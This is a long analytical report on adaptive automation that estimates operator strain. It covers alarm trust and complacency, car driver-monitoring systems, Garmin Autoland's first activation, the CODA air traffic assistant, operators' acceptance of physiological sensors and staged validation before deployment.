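Accurate feedback affects people's reports too. Van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues (2015), in *In Sync*, found that self-reported stress matched heart rate more closely when people could see their heart rate. Participants may have become better at noticing stress, or they may have reported what the screen led them to expect. Ratings from operators who can see a strain estimate are therefore not an independent check on it. Researchers comparing the two should hide the estimate until operators have given their ratings.

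### Complacency and the expectation of rescue

Adaptive automation could reduce complacency by giving operators regular manual work. It could also increase complacency, because operators who are told the system is watching over them have a reason to relax. To test this directly, researchers could give people adaptive, fixed or operator-controlled automation, make it fail without warning and count how many failures they catch.

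The experiments that used measured strain to control automation only partly test whether adapting to strain affects complacency. In Bailey's experiment, students did not spot significantly more unflagged gauge failures when their own EEG controlled when tracking was automated. But the experiment had no group with fixed automation, and the automation that failed was not the part that adapted. The helicopter researchers suspected that guidance had made pilots complacent but did not measure complacency. These results give no good reason to think that adapting to strain reduces complacency, and they are too weak to show that it increases complacency.

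Of the sham experiments, Villa's card game comes closest to testing whether people take on more when they expect help. Players turned over cards to win points and could stop at any time, but they lost many points if they turned over a loss card. On average, they did not turn over clearly more cards when they thought the system was helping, but those who expected to gain more from it took more risks when they thought it was on.

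That link is suggestive at best. Villa and colleagues did not control how much help each person expected, so some other trait could explain both the high expectations and the risk-taking. Adding expectations to the statistical model also did not improve its predictions. And the players thought the system was making them sharper, which is different from thinking it would rescue them.

The example shift shows how an operator could come to expect the system to step in when they are overloaded. The operator is coping in 730 of the 740 windows without an alarm, and so learns from experience that no alarm means no problem. But the operator would have coped in most of those windows anyway, and the system misses 10 of the 48 windows in which the operator is overloaded. If the operator takes on enough extra work to be overloaded 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the system misses 38 overloaded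 windows instead of 10.

Even then, the operator is overloaded without help in fewer than the 48 windows they would have faced with no system and the original workload. The number would reach 48 only if the operator were overloaded a quarter of the time. But this calculation favors the system, because it assumes that help always removes the overload and that the operator copes with the missed windows as well as before. An operator who has stopped planning ahead or putting off less urgent tasks may cope much worse.

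### When operators reject the help

Too little trust can also make a system useless. Schuler and Yang describe an experiment by Bliss in which just under 10 per cent of participants responded to alarms in an all-or-nothing way, ignoring those that were right 25 per cent of the time and following those that were right 75 per cent of the time. In the example shift, only 17 per cent of alarms are right, so operators would have good reason to refuse the help or switch it off. They would then lose the 38 correct alarms as well.

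At the end of Schuler and Yang's experiment, 15 of the 41 students still almost never acted on an alarm without looking at the photographs first. They call this extreme disuse, but it includes students who checked every alarm and then acted on the correct ones, which is different from refusing alarms without thinking. Checking was fairly reasonable, since the alarms were wrong 30 per cent of the time. But an operator who is really overloaded may have no time to check, and undoing an unwanted change adds work.

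High expectations may also lead to disappointment. The students in von Felten's study rated the usability of the mouse at 83 out of 100 without the supposed AI and 73 with the dummy sensor, although they had expected the sensor to improve their performance. The evidence is weak, because one test found a significant difference (p = 0.02) but another, better suited to the data, did not (p = 0.10). Some students also found it distracting to keep a hand on the sensor. Even so, if a company oversells strain sensing, users may trust it too much at first and reject it later.

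### Ways to keep trust in proportion

Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users. This group did not have detectably lower expectations than participants who heard the system praised.

Some of them may not have taken in the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description of a system that supposedly read stress from their faces. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. This group expected about as many correct answers with the AI as without it, while the others expected about 20 more out of 200. But the first group still expected to be faster with the AI and to do slightly better overall. A warning therefore needs a comprehension check, and even that may not be enough. Nobody did the task, so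 the follow-up measured only expectations.

Honeywell's warning about the yellow boxes in its strain-based system was more specific, but its effect is unknown because the researchers did not compare trained participants with people who had no such training. The warning also concerned the accuracy of the automation, not that of the strain sensors.

**Letting people check.** Schuler and Yang report that in work by Bliss, people who could not check individual alarms were much more likely to follow all of them. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, giving people information to check alarms made them less inclined to ignore alarms after false ones. These findings come from ordinary alarms, and strain estimates are harder to check. The obvious comparison is with how the operator feels, but the false-feedback experiments show that a reading can change how the operator feels. Task information,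 such as the number of aircraft waiting for a clearance, would be a more independent check.

**Showing confidence.** Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots an extra, middle level of alert for aircraft that were hard to classify. Overall, the pilots did no better with three levels than with two. In the first experiment, the extra level sped up their responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was hard, which is worrying for a display meant for overloaded people. However, the three-level alert was slightly worse at separating conflicts from safe passes, which may have hidden a benefit of the extra level. Sorkin and colleagues had earlier found that graded alerts did help when tracking was difficult. All of these alerts were about outside events, so applying the results to strain estimates is an inference. The Army study's transparent display showed pilots their modelled workload, but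 not how certain the model was.

**Training with failures.** The students in Schuler and Yang's study experienced 20 errors in 100 trials, with feedback each time, and many still stopped checking. Exposure to errors is evidently not enough when checking loses them points. But every student had the same experience, so the study can't show whether training designed around failures would work better. For strain-based systems, trainers could raise the traffic in a simulator while secretly disabling the help, so that operators experience being overloaded without rescue. This would directly address the expectation of rescue, but the case for it rests on reasoning, not on trials with strain sensors.

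**Requiring consent.** The Army study tested consent using workload values from a model rather than sensors, and its gaze results suggest that consent may not reduce complacency. In Bailey's button experiment, students chose when to get help instead of approving a system's suggestions. So neither study asked operators to approve help that strain sensors had proposed.

Asking for consent before automating a task protects operators from false alarms, provided that they trust their own judgement enough to refuse. Given the results with false feedback, it seems safer to ask "Automate fuel?" than to tell operators that they are overloaded, which might convince someone who was coping that they were not. Asking for consent does not help when the system misses an overload, because no request is made. Operators may even take the lack of a request as a sign that they are coping.

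## What systems already in use show

Systems in public use make cruder assessments than the experimental prototypes, such as whether a driver is drowsy or looking away, or whether a pilot can still fly. These assessments do not measure workload, so the systems will usually classify an overloaded driver who watches the road as attentive. But they do show what happens in everyday use when software acts on a guess about a person.

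| What the system does | Where it is in service | What it goes by | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | New cars in the EU, many elsewhere | Steering, driving time, eyelids, gaze | An unnecessary beep |
| Changes its own behaviour | Some of the newest cars | Eyelids, gaze | Earlier warnings or braking |
| Takes control | Some new cars, over 2,500 private and business aircraft | Closed eyes, no response, cabin pressure, a button | An unwanted stop or landing |

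The European Union has required all new cars to detect driver fatigue since July 2024, and its requirement to detect distraction extends to all new cars in 2026. Both dates come from *ADAC investigates sensors that could prevent crashes caused by fatigue or distraction*, published by the FIA, the international motoring federation.

### Steering, eyelids and gaze

Many drowsiness warning systems estimate tiredness from steering, speed and driving time without observing the driver directly, and the simplest are only timers, as the German motoring club ADAC explains. A timer cannot distinguish a rested driver from a sleepless one. Steering is more informative, but it is subject to the masking problem because a steady course is weaker evidence of alertness when the car helps to keep itself in lane.

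Newer systems use a camera, such as the infrared one above the central screen in Subaru's DriverFocus. It measures how long the driver's eyes stay closed and what share of the time they are closed. The first drowsiness warning is one beep and a message to take a break. The second is five beeps, and the third keeps beeping until the camera detects open eyes. To detect distraction, the software tracks the driver's eyes and head, and it suppresses the distraction warning while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing.

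Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets time thresholds for distraction, sleep and unresponsiveness in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). A single look away from the road of three to four seconds is a long distraction, and glances away that add up to ten seconds within any 30 count as a short distraction. Closing the eyes for one or two seconds counts as a microsleep, and three seconds counts as sleep. After six seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 170 metres, the driver is classed as unresponsive.

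Signs of drowsiness are less visible, so the protocol sets the limit at a score above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a self-rating from 1 to 9, or at an equivalent measure.

### What drivers say about the alerts

Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Of the 1,163 who had recently received a drowsiness alert, 81 per cent said they had at some time received one when they were not drowsy, and only 12 per cent said they had ever received one when they were about to fall asleep.

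Those figures are shares of drivers, not of alerts, so the 81 per cent includes anyone who had nine correct warnings and one false one. A driver can also be dangerously drowsy without being about to fall asleep. Still, a high share of false alarms is likely when drowsiness is rare, and Cox and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which observers saw drowsiness or fatigue in less than 2 per cent of sampled segments. Subaru's detector must be far more specific than the 80 per cent assumed in the example shift, since 63 per cent of drivers had heard no drowsiness alert in the past 30 days.

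Distraction alerts were much more common, and 43 per cent of the drivers who got them felt that most or all of the alerts came when they were not distracted. Many had been adjusting the radio or navigation, which Cox and colleagues count as distraction whatever the driver thinks. Just over half had been changing lanes, probably without signalling, because the turn signal switches the warning off. As with workload labels, the number of false alarms depends on whose definition of distraction is used. The clearest system errors were reported by 595 drivers who said they had rarely or never looked away. Of these, 31 per cent had been shifting in their seat and 13 per cent touching their face or head.

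Only 9 per cent recalled a time when an alert should have come and did not, which Cox and colleagues interpret as a low rate of misses. This is weak evidence, because a driver who fails to notice their own drowsiness is unlikely to notice that a warning is missing.

Most owners kept the system on. Among those with a driver profile, 4 per cent had switched it off in the profile, mainly because of too many alerts (41 per cent) and annoyance (40 per cent). Otherwise, the system usually comes back on with the ignition, so some owners may have left it on out of inertia. The sample is also biased in the system's favour, since only 1.7 per cent of the owners Subaru emailed completed the survey and 69 per cent of them were over 60. Older people drive distracted or drowsy less often, so they get fewer alerts.

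The British magazine What Car? drove six new models around a ten-mile loop for *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), once attentively and once with deliberate lapses. On the attentive lap, four gave no false distraction alerts, the MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. A Kia EV3 displayed a tiredness warning after a single yawn, and the MG repeatedly displayed one after five minutes of driving. One attentive lap per car is too little to estimate a false-alert rate, and because nobody drove while sleepy, the test did not measure missed drowsiness.

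Car safety rating bodies have started to treat annoyance as a safety problem. The chief executive of ANCAP, the Australasian body, told the journalist Dave Kavermann that it now also looks at whether systems are so intrusive that drivers switch them off. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a car can lose its points for driver monitoring if road tests reveal serious problems with driver acceptance.

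It is less clear whether the warnings prevent crashes. *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), from the insurers' Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared claims for Mazdas with different packages of features. One feature, Driver Attention Alert, uses the forward camera and other vehicle data to look for fatigue and inattention. Adding it did not reduce claims further. HLDI suggests this may be because the feature works only on roads with lanes and at 41 to 86 mph.

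The claims data also don't include the type of crash. If drowsiness caused 2 per cent of claims and the alert prevented a quarter of those, total claims would fall by only 0.5 per cent, which would be very hard to detect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large overall benefit than against a useful effect on tired drivers.

### Cars that adjust their help to the driver

In 2026 Euro NCAP began giving points to cars that link driver monitoring to the rest of the safety equipment. This is adaptive automation, but it responds to the driver's gaze and eyelids instead of workload. When the monitor classifies a driver as distracted or impaired, the collision warning or automatic braking has to come at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. Lane support also becomes more sensitive. For an attentive driver it becomes less sensitive, and the car can suppress it altogether.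 Drivers can't override the change by hand.

A false alarm does little harm here, because an attentive driver only gets a warning or braking 0.2 seconds early, or about seven metres at 130 km/h. A miss may be worse. The monitor can classify drivers as attentive when their eyes face forward but their minds are elsewhere, and they then get less lane support than they would in a car that never adjusted it. Designers meant the reduction to spare attentive drivers needless beeps, and it probably does, but it makes drivers' protection depend on the monitor's estimate of their attention.

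The feedback problems seen in the workload systems are milder here. Earlier braking doesn't change where the driver is looking, so it hardly masks the signal. The protocol also requires a delay, usually two seconds, between the end of a distraction and the return to normal sensitivity, which prevents very rapid switching.

The BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT were the first cars to earn five stars under the new rules, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the iX3's monitor was good at detecting fatigue and impairment but less sensitive to short-term distraction. An Auto Express writer found the driver-assistance systems in the iX3 and the Polestar 3 much less intrusive than usual, though that is one person's impression. The cars are too new for crash records to show whether the link helps.

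### Offering automation to a drowsy driver

In September 2025 some Tesla drivers began to see the message "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused", as quoted in MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025). FSD, or Full Self-Driving, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over.

The objection to suggesting FSD to a drowsy driver is that tired people supervise poorly. People lose vigilance when they passively watch automation, and drowsiness makes a sudden takeover harder. A commentator quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) saw a contradiction between requiring drivers to be alert and suggesting FSD when they are not. Tesla's manual page *Driver Drowsiness Warning* instead advises drivers to consider stopping and resting. The warning works only while self-driving is off, so a driver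 who turns on FSD loses the warning and depends on FSD's own attention checks.

Tesla's only argument in the message is that assistance helps the driver stay focused. The same commentator made a stronger case, that the car offers help just when human performance is compromised. Assistance should be compared with the same drowsy person steering unaided, and if that person falls asleep, a car that stays in its lane is better than one that doesn't. Euro NCAP accepts assisted driving as a response to microsleep and sleep, but for ordinary drowsiness it gives points only for a warning, which can be a suggested rest area, and for more sensitive braking and lane support.

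The disagreement turns on what the driver would have done without the offer. Suppose a share s of the drivers who accept it would otherwise have stopped to rest. If driving drowsy carries a risk R unaided and A with assistance, and resting removes the risk, the offer reduces danger only when

A < (1 − s) × R.

If one in five drowsy drivers would have stopped without assistance, assistance has to cut the risk of drowsy driving by more than 20 per cent to bring a net benefit. If nearly all would have driven on anyway, a small reduction is enough. Neither the share who would have stopped nor the size of the reduction is known. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but its clearest data came from older BMW and Nissan systems and from drivers in general, most of whom would have been alert.

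Drivers also adapt to the monitor. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which escalating reminders changed drivers' behaviour, but the longer people used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after the alerts stopped. A monitor that checks for a particular behaviour can train people to produce it. Carscoops reports at least three recent online videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The monitor may have failed to detect a sleeping driver in these cases, but in at least one it is unclear which assistance system was on, and videos can't show how often this happens.

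### Impairment detection and 227 billion trips

A 2021 law requires the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to mandate technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. NHTSA has not issued the rule, and false positives are a main reason. Its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), concludes that error rates around the legal alcohol limit are still unacceptably high. No car in production can measure alcohol at that limit without the driver's active cooperation.

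NHTSA estimates that technology for detecting impaired drivers, even if 99.9 per cent accurate, could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired ones missed. That estimate looks too low. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so checking each trip once at that accuracy would produce about 227 million errors.

Most alarms from a system that detects alcohol-impaired drivers would be false, even if the system were highly accurate. One report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, which is roughly one trip in 1,800 if each episode is one trip. With a sensitivity and specificity of 99.9 per cent, the system would correctly flag almost all of those trips, but it would also flag 227 million sober ones, so only about 36 per cent of its alarms would be right. That could be acceptable for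 a warning light, but not for a system that prevents the car from starting, particularly if someone needs the car to reach a hospital.

Another unsolved problem, according to a 2024 NHTSA notice, is telling alcohol impairment, drowsiness and distraction apart. Each needs a different response. For example, a beep can get a distracted driver to look up, but it won't make a drunk driver fit to drive.

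The response is also riskier once the car is moving, since stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash. Euro NCAP nevertheless gives points for an emergency function that slows the car when the driver is unresponsive, and it allows the car to stop in its original lane if necessary. What Car? reports that Volvo's EX90 stops itself in a safe place. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, any response from the driver ends the intervention. This is a sensible safeguard, because a driver who is awake can correct a false alarm in a second or two, when a real emergency would leave little time for anything more elaborate.

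### The pilots who were not incapacitated

Estimating a pilot's state from brain or heart signals is still at the research stage, like the helicopter checklist and flight-training experiments. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, is already in service and lands the aircraft when the pilot can't. It picks an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control, lands and stops. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation in a real emergency. Regulators are still approving it for more aircraft, most recently the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

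In its first in-service activation, Garmin Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" although the pilots were not incapacitated. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. When the cabin altitude passed its limit, the emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged "exactly as designed", according to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). The aircraft flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely.

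Autoland's trigger correctly detected low cabin pressure, but the pilots were not incapacitated. Low pressure can make pilots pass out, but not if their oxygen masks work, and nothing measured whether these two were conscious. The pilots could have cancelled Autoland. The operator told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that they chose to leave it on because the situation was complex. A crew's failure to intervene is therefore poor evidence that the crew is unable to.

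Nobody was hurt, but the wrong inference meant that controllers and nearby aircraft heard a false report about the crew. One pilot said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice added that they could not change it without cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed the cockpit controls for frightened passengers and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want.

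The larger problem is that a false alarm can activate Garmin's Autoland in a situation for which nobody showed it was safe enough. Regulators let Garmin build Autoland to lower reliability standards than airliners' automatic landing systems because they assumed that the alternative was an aircraft with no pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system failed in one landing out of 1,000. It would rescue an unconscious crew the other 999 times, but it would add risk for a crew that would fail less often when landing by hand.

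The pilots were also supervising a system they may have known little about. The flight manual only outlines it and leaves out, for instance, that it can't abandon a landing and try again. Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the US Federal Aviation Administration said it was investigating. The single activation involved a false inference, but one case is almost no evidence of the long-run rate.

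### What an empty accident record proves

None of these regulators, insurers' institutes or news outlets describes an accident that investigators traced to a misread workload estimate. However, they did not set out to find one, and there are good reasons why such a case might never become known.

The first is that systems that act on a workload estimate are rarely in service, so they have had few chances to cause an accident. Overload also leaves no trace at the scene. Even phone use, which leaves a digital record, seldom reaches the official statistics. *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports* compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps. The apps had recorded phone use within ten seconds of 4 to 5 per cent of crashes, while the police noted it in less than 1 per cent, an undercount of at least sevenfold. Witnesses can't easily see what a driver is doing with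 a phone and drivers are reluctant to admit it, as the institute's president says in IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Drowsiness also appears to be undercounted. Official figures give 633 deaths in US crashes involving a drowsy driver in 2023, and a study that Cox and colleagues cite puts the real number about nine times higher.

Near misses are even less visible, because without damage there is usually no claim or police report. Manufacturers also hold much of the information outsiders need. HLDI relied on Mazda to learn which cars had which features, and Cox and colleagues relied on Subaru to reach the owners. The King Air case became public partly because the aircraft broadcast its mistake by radio, but outsiders have no way to notice when a car brakes a fraction of a second early for an attentive driver.

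A year with no recorded accidents of this kind is compatible with a true rate of about 20 a year. If investigators recorded an average of three a year, about one year in 20 would still have none by chance. If they recognised only one case in seven, as with phones, those three would represent 21 real accidents. Calculating the risk per hour of use would also require the number of hours operators spend with such systems, which nobody has published.

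## What operators say they would accept

Before a system is built, operators can point out problems that accident records can't show, such as that a controller would refuse to wear an EEG cap, or that software might take over an instruction the controller was delaying on purpose. Workshops, interviews and surveys are good for finding likely misuse, missing requirements and the conditions operators would set, but much worse for predicting behaviour under load. For example, a controller in a meeting room can judge whether ten seconds seems long enough to refuse a handoff, but only a busy simulation can show whether they would notice the offer.

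In the European project CODA, researchers designed an assistant that takes over some of a controller's work, depending on traffic, tasks and the controller's mental state. *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, reports an early discussion with three former controllers. The controllers said that some stress makes them more efficient, so a system that reacted to every rise in stress would take work from people who were doing well. They also warned against too many notifications and against software that interferes with the controller's plan. At that stage, the designers assumed that controllers could not override the assistant, but the later design lets them do so.

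### CODA's three modes

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe that later design in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. They refined it in three workshops at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

| Mode | What the assistant does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
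| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for confirmation | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task and allows a short time for a veto | The assistant takes the task |

To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, task load and mental state from 1 to 3, both now and in the near future. For each of them it computes

score = w × current level + (1 − w) × predicted level,

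and compares the highest of the three scores with its thresholds. The thresholds for moving up and down differ, and a score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes.

Veyrié and colleagues' formula takes the highest score, so a high mental-state score alone can trigger a recommendation even when traffic is light. They intend mental state to count only alongside traffic or task load, but the formula doesn't require this. As with Honeywell's three gauges, each extra signal also adds its own false alarms.

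The assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong if the mental-state estimate is missing or uncertain, which is a reasonable precaution against taking over tasks because of a bad reading. However, if the signal fails during use, the rules also lower the mode from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, or from Proactive-Light to Manual. The EEG signal tends to be worst when the controller is busiest, so the assistant could stop helping when workload peaks. Heavy traffic alone can then bring back Proactive-Light, so an intermittent signal could make the mode switch back and forth despite the separate thresholds.

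The assistant may take only tasks that do not directly affect keeping aircraft apart, such as changing a transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route or preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. The controller must be able to see, interrupt and reclaim these tasks. The controller still detects and resolves conflicts, and handles any flight in a suspected conflict.

Whether a task qualifies can depend on its purpose. The assistant may recommend a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but not the same change to keep two aircraft apart. Software can't always distinguish the two. Veyrié and colleagues mention controllers who hold back an instruction to keep their options open for sequencing. The system could easily treat the withheld instruction as a routine task still to be done, so controllers would need a veto even if the strain estimate were perfect.

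### What the controllers asked for

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the school, took part in the workshops, along with five students. Four of the controllers came to the first workshop, and a different two came to each of the others. The two controllers at the last workshop made the most specific requests, and other controllers might well want something different.

Those two rejected the prototype's five-second veto. They wanted at least 10 seconds and preferably 15, and one suggested being able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. A longer window delays help, but its effect on safety depends on what the controller is doing. After a false alarm, a controller who is coping probably has enough attention to refuse. In real overload, the controller can ignore the message and still get help, whereas Proactive-Light requires a response from someone who may be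 too busy to give one. The veto is weakest when an overloaded controller doesn't notice that the assistant is taking a task that matters to their plan, and a 15-second window won't help if they never look at the message.

The operators wanted advance notice of mode changes, marked on a timeline of the next five or six minutes. One said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable" because controllers plan further ahead than that. A sensor that detects strain only after it has begun can't provide such notice, so the system has to predict strain. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that CODA's predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended to stay flat. The timeline would probably have to rely mostly on forecasts of traffic and tasks.

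The controllers wanted to see what the assistant was doing and what its task codes meant, but they preferred to open the details when they needed them rather than receive a stream of explanations. The word "FATIGUE" was enough to describe their own mental state. They also asked for a symbol on the radar screen beside anything the assistant had changed, which would make a wrong change easier to find.

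These findings are evidence only of acceptability. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether the interface improved workload, situation awareness, trust or the handling of traffic. The same limit applies to their 215 questionnaire judgements, some from the project's own partners, on whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation. Such judgements can help identify a rule that would surprise controllers, but they can't show when help works.

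### Who would see the data

Many controllers who might accept the assistant would object to its sensors. Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues (2023), in *Air Traffic Controllers’ Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing*, surveyed 174 French controllers, trainees and instructors. Of these, 72 per cent expected physiological monitoring to make them feel worse at work, and only one person expected to feel better.

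| Proposal | Median acceptance out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Feedback that only the controller sees | 100 |
| Anonymous data used to improve tools | 65 |
| Personal data that a superior, colleague or safety centre can see | 0 |
| Smartwatch for heart rate | 65 |
| Remote infrared camera for eye movements | 60 |
| Chest belt for heart rate | 20 |
| Wearable EEG devices, on average | 6 |
| Eye-tracking glasses | 5 |
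| Webcam for heart rate | 0 |

Controllers need a medical certificate to work, and some feared that a sensor might reveal a heart condition and end their career. At the last CODA workshop, however, controllers suggested alerting a supervisor when a controller is overloaded or fatigued. Most of the survey's respondents wanted to keep that kind of information to themselves.

The medians also don't show that, on most questions, the working controllers split into two camps, one strongly in favour and one strongly against. The 18 who had already used such sensors at work were generally more favourable. Experience may have reassured them, or people who liked the idea may have been more willing to try it. Of all respondents, 78 per cent would accept monitoring in a temporary study, so finding volunteers for an experiment is weak evidence that people would accept the same sensors on every shift.

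Pilots' objections are harder to separate from their other worries about automation. For *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked 231 aviation professionals, not all of them pilots, to imagine flying alone while an AI on the ground tracked their heart, brain and eyes. Of those who answered, 52 per cent leaned towards accepting this and 35 per cent leaned against. But the scenario also removed the second pilot, which some respondents objected to, so the survey can't show how many would accept the same sensors in a normal two-person cockpit.

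On privacy, 44 per cent of respondents doubted that their data would stay confidential and 37 per cent trusted that it would. The average rating was 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, which leans slightly towards distrust because the midpoint is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga assumes. One respondent predicted that the initiative would end at once if pilots knew that employers could use the data against them.

Professional bodies have responded to such fears by setting conditions. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations, accepts monitoring of heart rate, eyes or EEG only if it is voluntary, serves safety and is not used for surveillance, punishment or commercial purposes. It also says that AI should only offer options and that the pilot should start any action, which would rule out a mode like Proactive-Strong in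 the cockpit. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, wants workplace recordings to be used only for safety investigations, with an agreed limit on how long employers may keep them. These are negotiating positions, so they may be stricter or looser than what individual members would accept.

Truck drivers already work with cameras pointed at them, and most dislike it. In a survey by ATRI, an American trucking research institute, 650 drivers who used driver-facing cameras rated their approval of them at an average of 2.24 out of 10. Road-facing cameras scored 8.19, according to Truckers News' *Privacy a top concern for truckers' dislike of driver-facing cameras*. Drivers seem to object much more to being watched than to having a camera in the cab. ATRI also attributes the low approval to unclear company policies and drivers' limited experience with the systems.

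People can dislike being watched and still believe that monitoring works. Australia's heavy vehicle regulator commissioned interviews with nearly 80 people at 12 freight and bus companies, and almost all of them believed in the benefits of detecting fatigue and distraction (NHVR, 2020). However, the companies had volunteered, and the interviewees included owners and safety staff as well as drivers.

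### How resistance distorts the estimate

A system that operators resent may also measure them badly. None of these surveys tested this, but it follows from how the sensors work.

Someone with an uncomfortable cap or belt will move it, scratch under it or take it off. Movement adds noise to the signal, and a cap taken off after two hours provides no data for the end of the shift, when fatigue is most likely. People forced to keep it on also learn that their comfort doesn't matter. One controller in the French survey already complained that, for management, "Ergonomics is always an afterthought".

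Worry about being watched can raise strain, and the sensors can't separate it from strain caused by traffic. Alerts may add to the strain. Jones's *Tampering with technology* quotes a truck driver who said that following-distance buzzers "dramatically increase anxiety". If a strain-based system sounded such an alert, the driver's reaction could raise the strain estimate again and trigger another alert.

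Fear can also corrupt the training data, because many models learn from operators' own workload ratings, and people who fear for their jobs have a reason to rate themselves as coping. Suppose the sensor readings identify overload perfectly, but operators report only 40 per cent of their overloaded periods as overload. A classifier that picks the more likely label will learn to label those readings "normal" and will never raise an alarm. It will also score well on test data with the same false labels. A controller who hides strain from the software may also hide it from the supervisor, and miss a break or a smaller sector that would have helped.

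**Avoidance and gaming.** Some truck drivers disable safety systems, which is the problem Jones's article addresses. A disabled sensor is easier to detect than an operator who has learned to produce the right signal, as some drivers do with hands-on-wheel reminders. Slow breathing can raise heart-rate variability, which a simple system may classify as low workload. Operators who want less work could try to lower it. An employer who discovers this may add monitoring, which gives operators even more reason to fool the system.

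Keeping the data on the operator's own workstation and deleting it after the shift would give operators much less reason to hide strain. It would also make errors in the estimate harder to investigate, so operators and employers would have to agree on what to keep, whatever the law allows. If wearing the sensors is voluntary, the system has to work safely for people who decline. CODA's design partly provides for this, because traffic and task load can trigger recommendations without body sensors.

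### Consent, explanation and the work of checking

Operators' wish to be asked for consent fits the experimental results fairly well. Proactive-Light works much like the voluntary handoffs in the US Army study, which improved pilots' comprehension without noticeably raising their workload ratings. But Proactive-Light requires an answer each time, so giving consent could become a burden if the trigger produces many false alarms.

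Explanations are less clearly helpful. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), 21 expert and student controllers worked with an AI that suggested how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Heat maps explaining the advice lowered an EEG measure of workload and made the controllers more willing to use the system. But controllers already know how to judge advice about aircraft, so the result may not apply to explanations of why software has classified them as strained. The Army study's contradictory results on transparency don't settle whether such explanations would help.

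Cartocci and colleagues also cite research in which explanations were most useful when the controller disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When the two agreed, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to the controller's workload. This fits the CODA workshops, where one controller said, "You don't want to lose time by checking".

CODA's simulation suggests that checking can use up the time the assistant saves. Bonelli describes a trial in Madrid in March 2025 where four controllers shared simulated traffic with an AI that managed some of the flights. Vigilance and situation awareness improved, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic, but mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to learning the system and partly to monitoring the AI's flights. With only four controllers, the trial could have missed a worthwhile reduction in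 workload. The AI also managed whole flights, which may need more monitoring than the small tasks discussed in the workshops.

A short reason for each proposed handoff, with more detail on request, would meet most of the controllers' wishes without giving them much more to monitor. The reason should describe the traffic, such as "six aircraft arriving in five minutes", so that the controller can check it against the radar. The final CODA prototype also keeps a small triangle on the screen that shows traffic, task load and the controller's estimated mental state. The controllers had asked to see the mental-state estimate only on request, and the false-feedback experiments are a good reason to follow that preference.

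## How to validate such a system before deployment

A good result on recorded data shows only that an estimate matches its label. Before the estimate controls anything, developers also need to know what the system would do in real work, whether that would help, and what happens when the estimate is wrong. The six stages below start with the least expensive tests. Developers should set the numerical threshold for each stopping criterion before the stage begins, because a team that has spent years on a system can usually find an excuse for a disappointing result.

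| Stage | Question | Measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | Does the label mark real overload? | Agreement between ratings, performance and observers | They disagree about which periods were overloaded |
| 2. New people, days and tasks | Does the estimate work outside its training data? | Sensitivity and specificity for each person | It fails for some people, and no check identifies them in advance |
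| 3. Silent running | What would the system have done in real work? | Alarms per shift, share of them real, time without a usable signal | More unneeded changes than operators agreed to accept |
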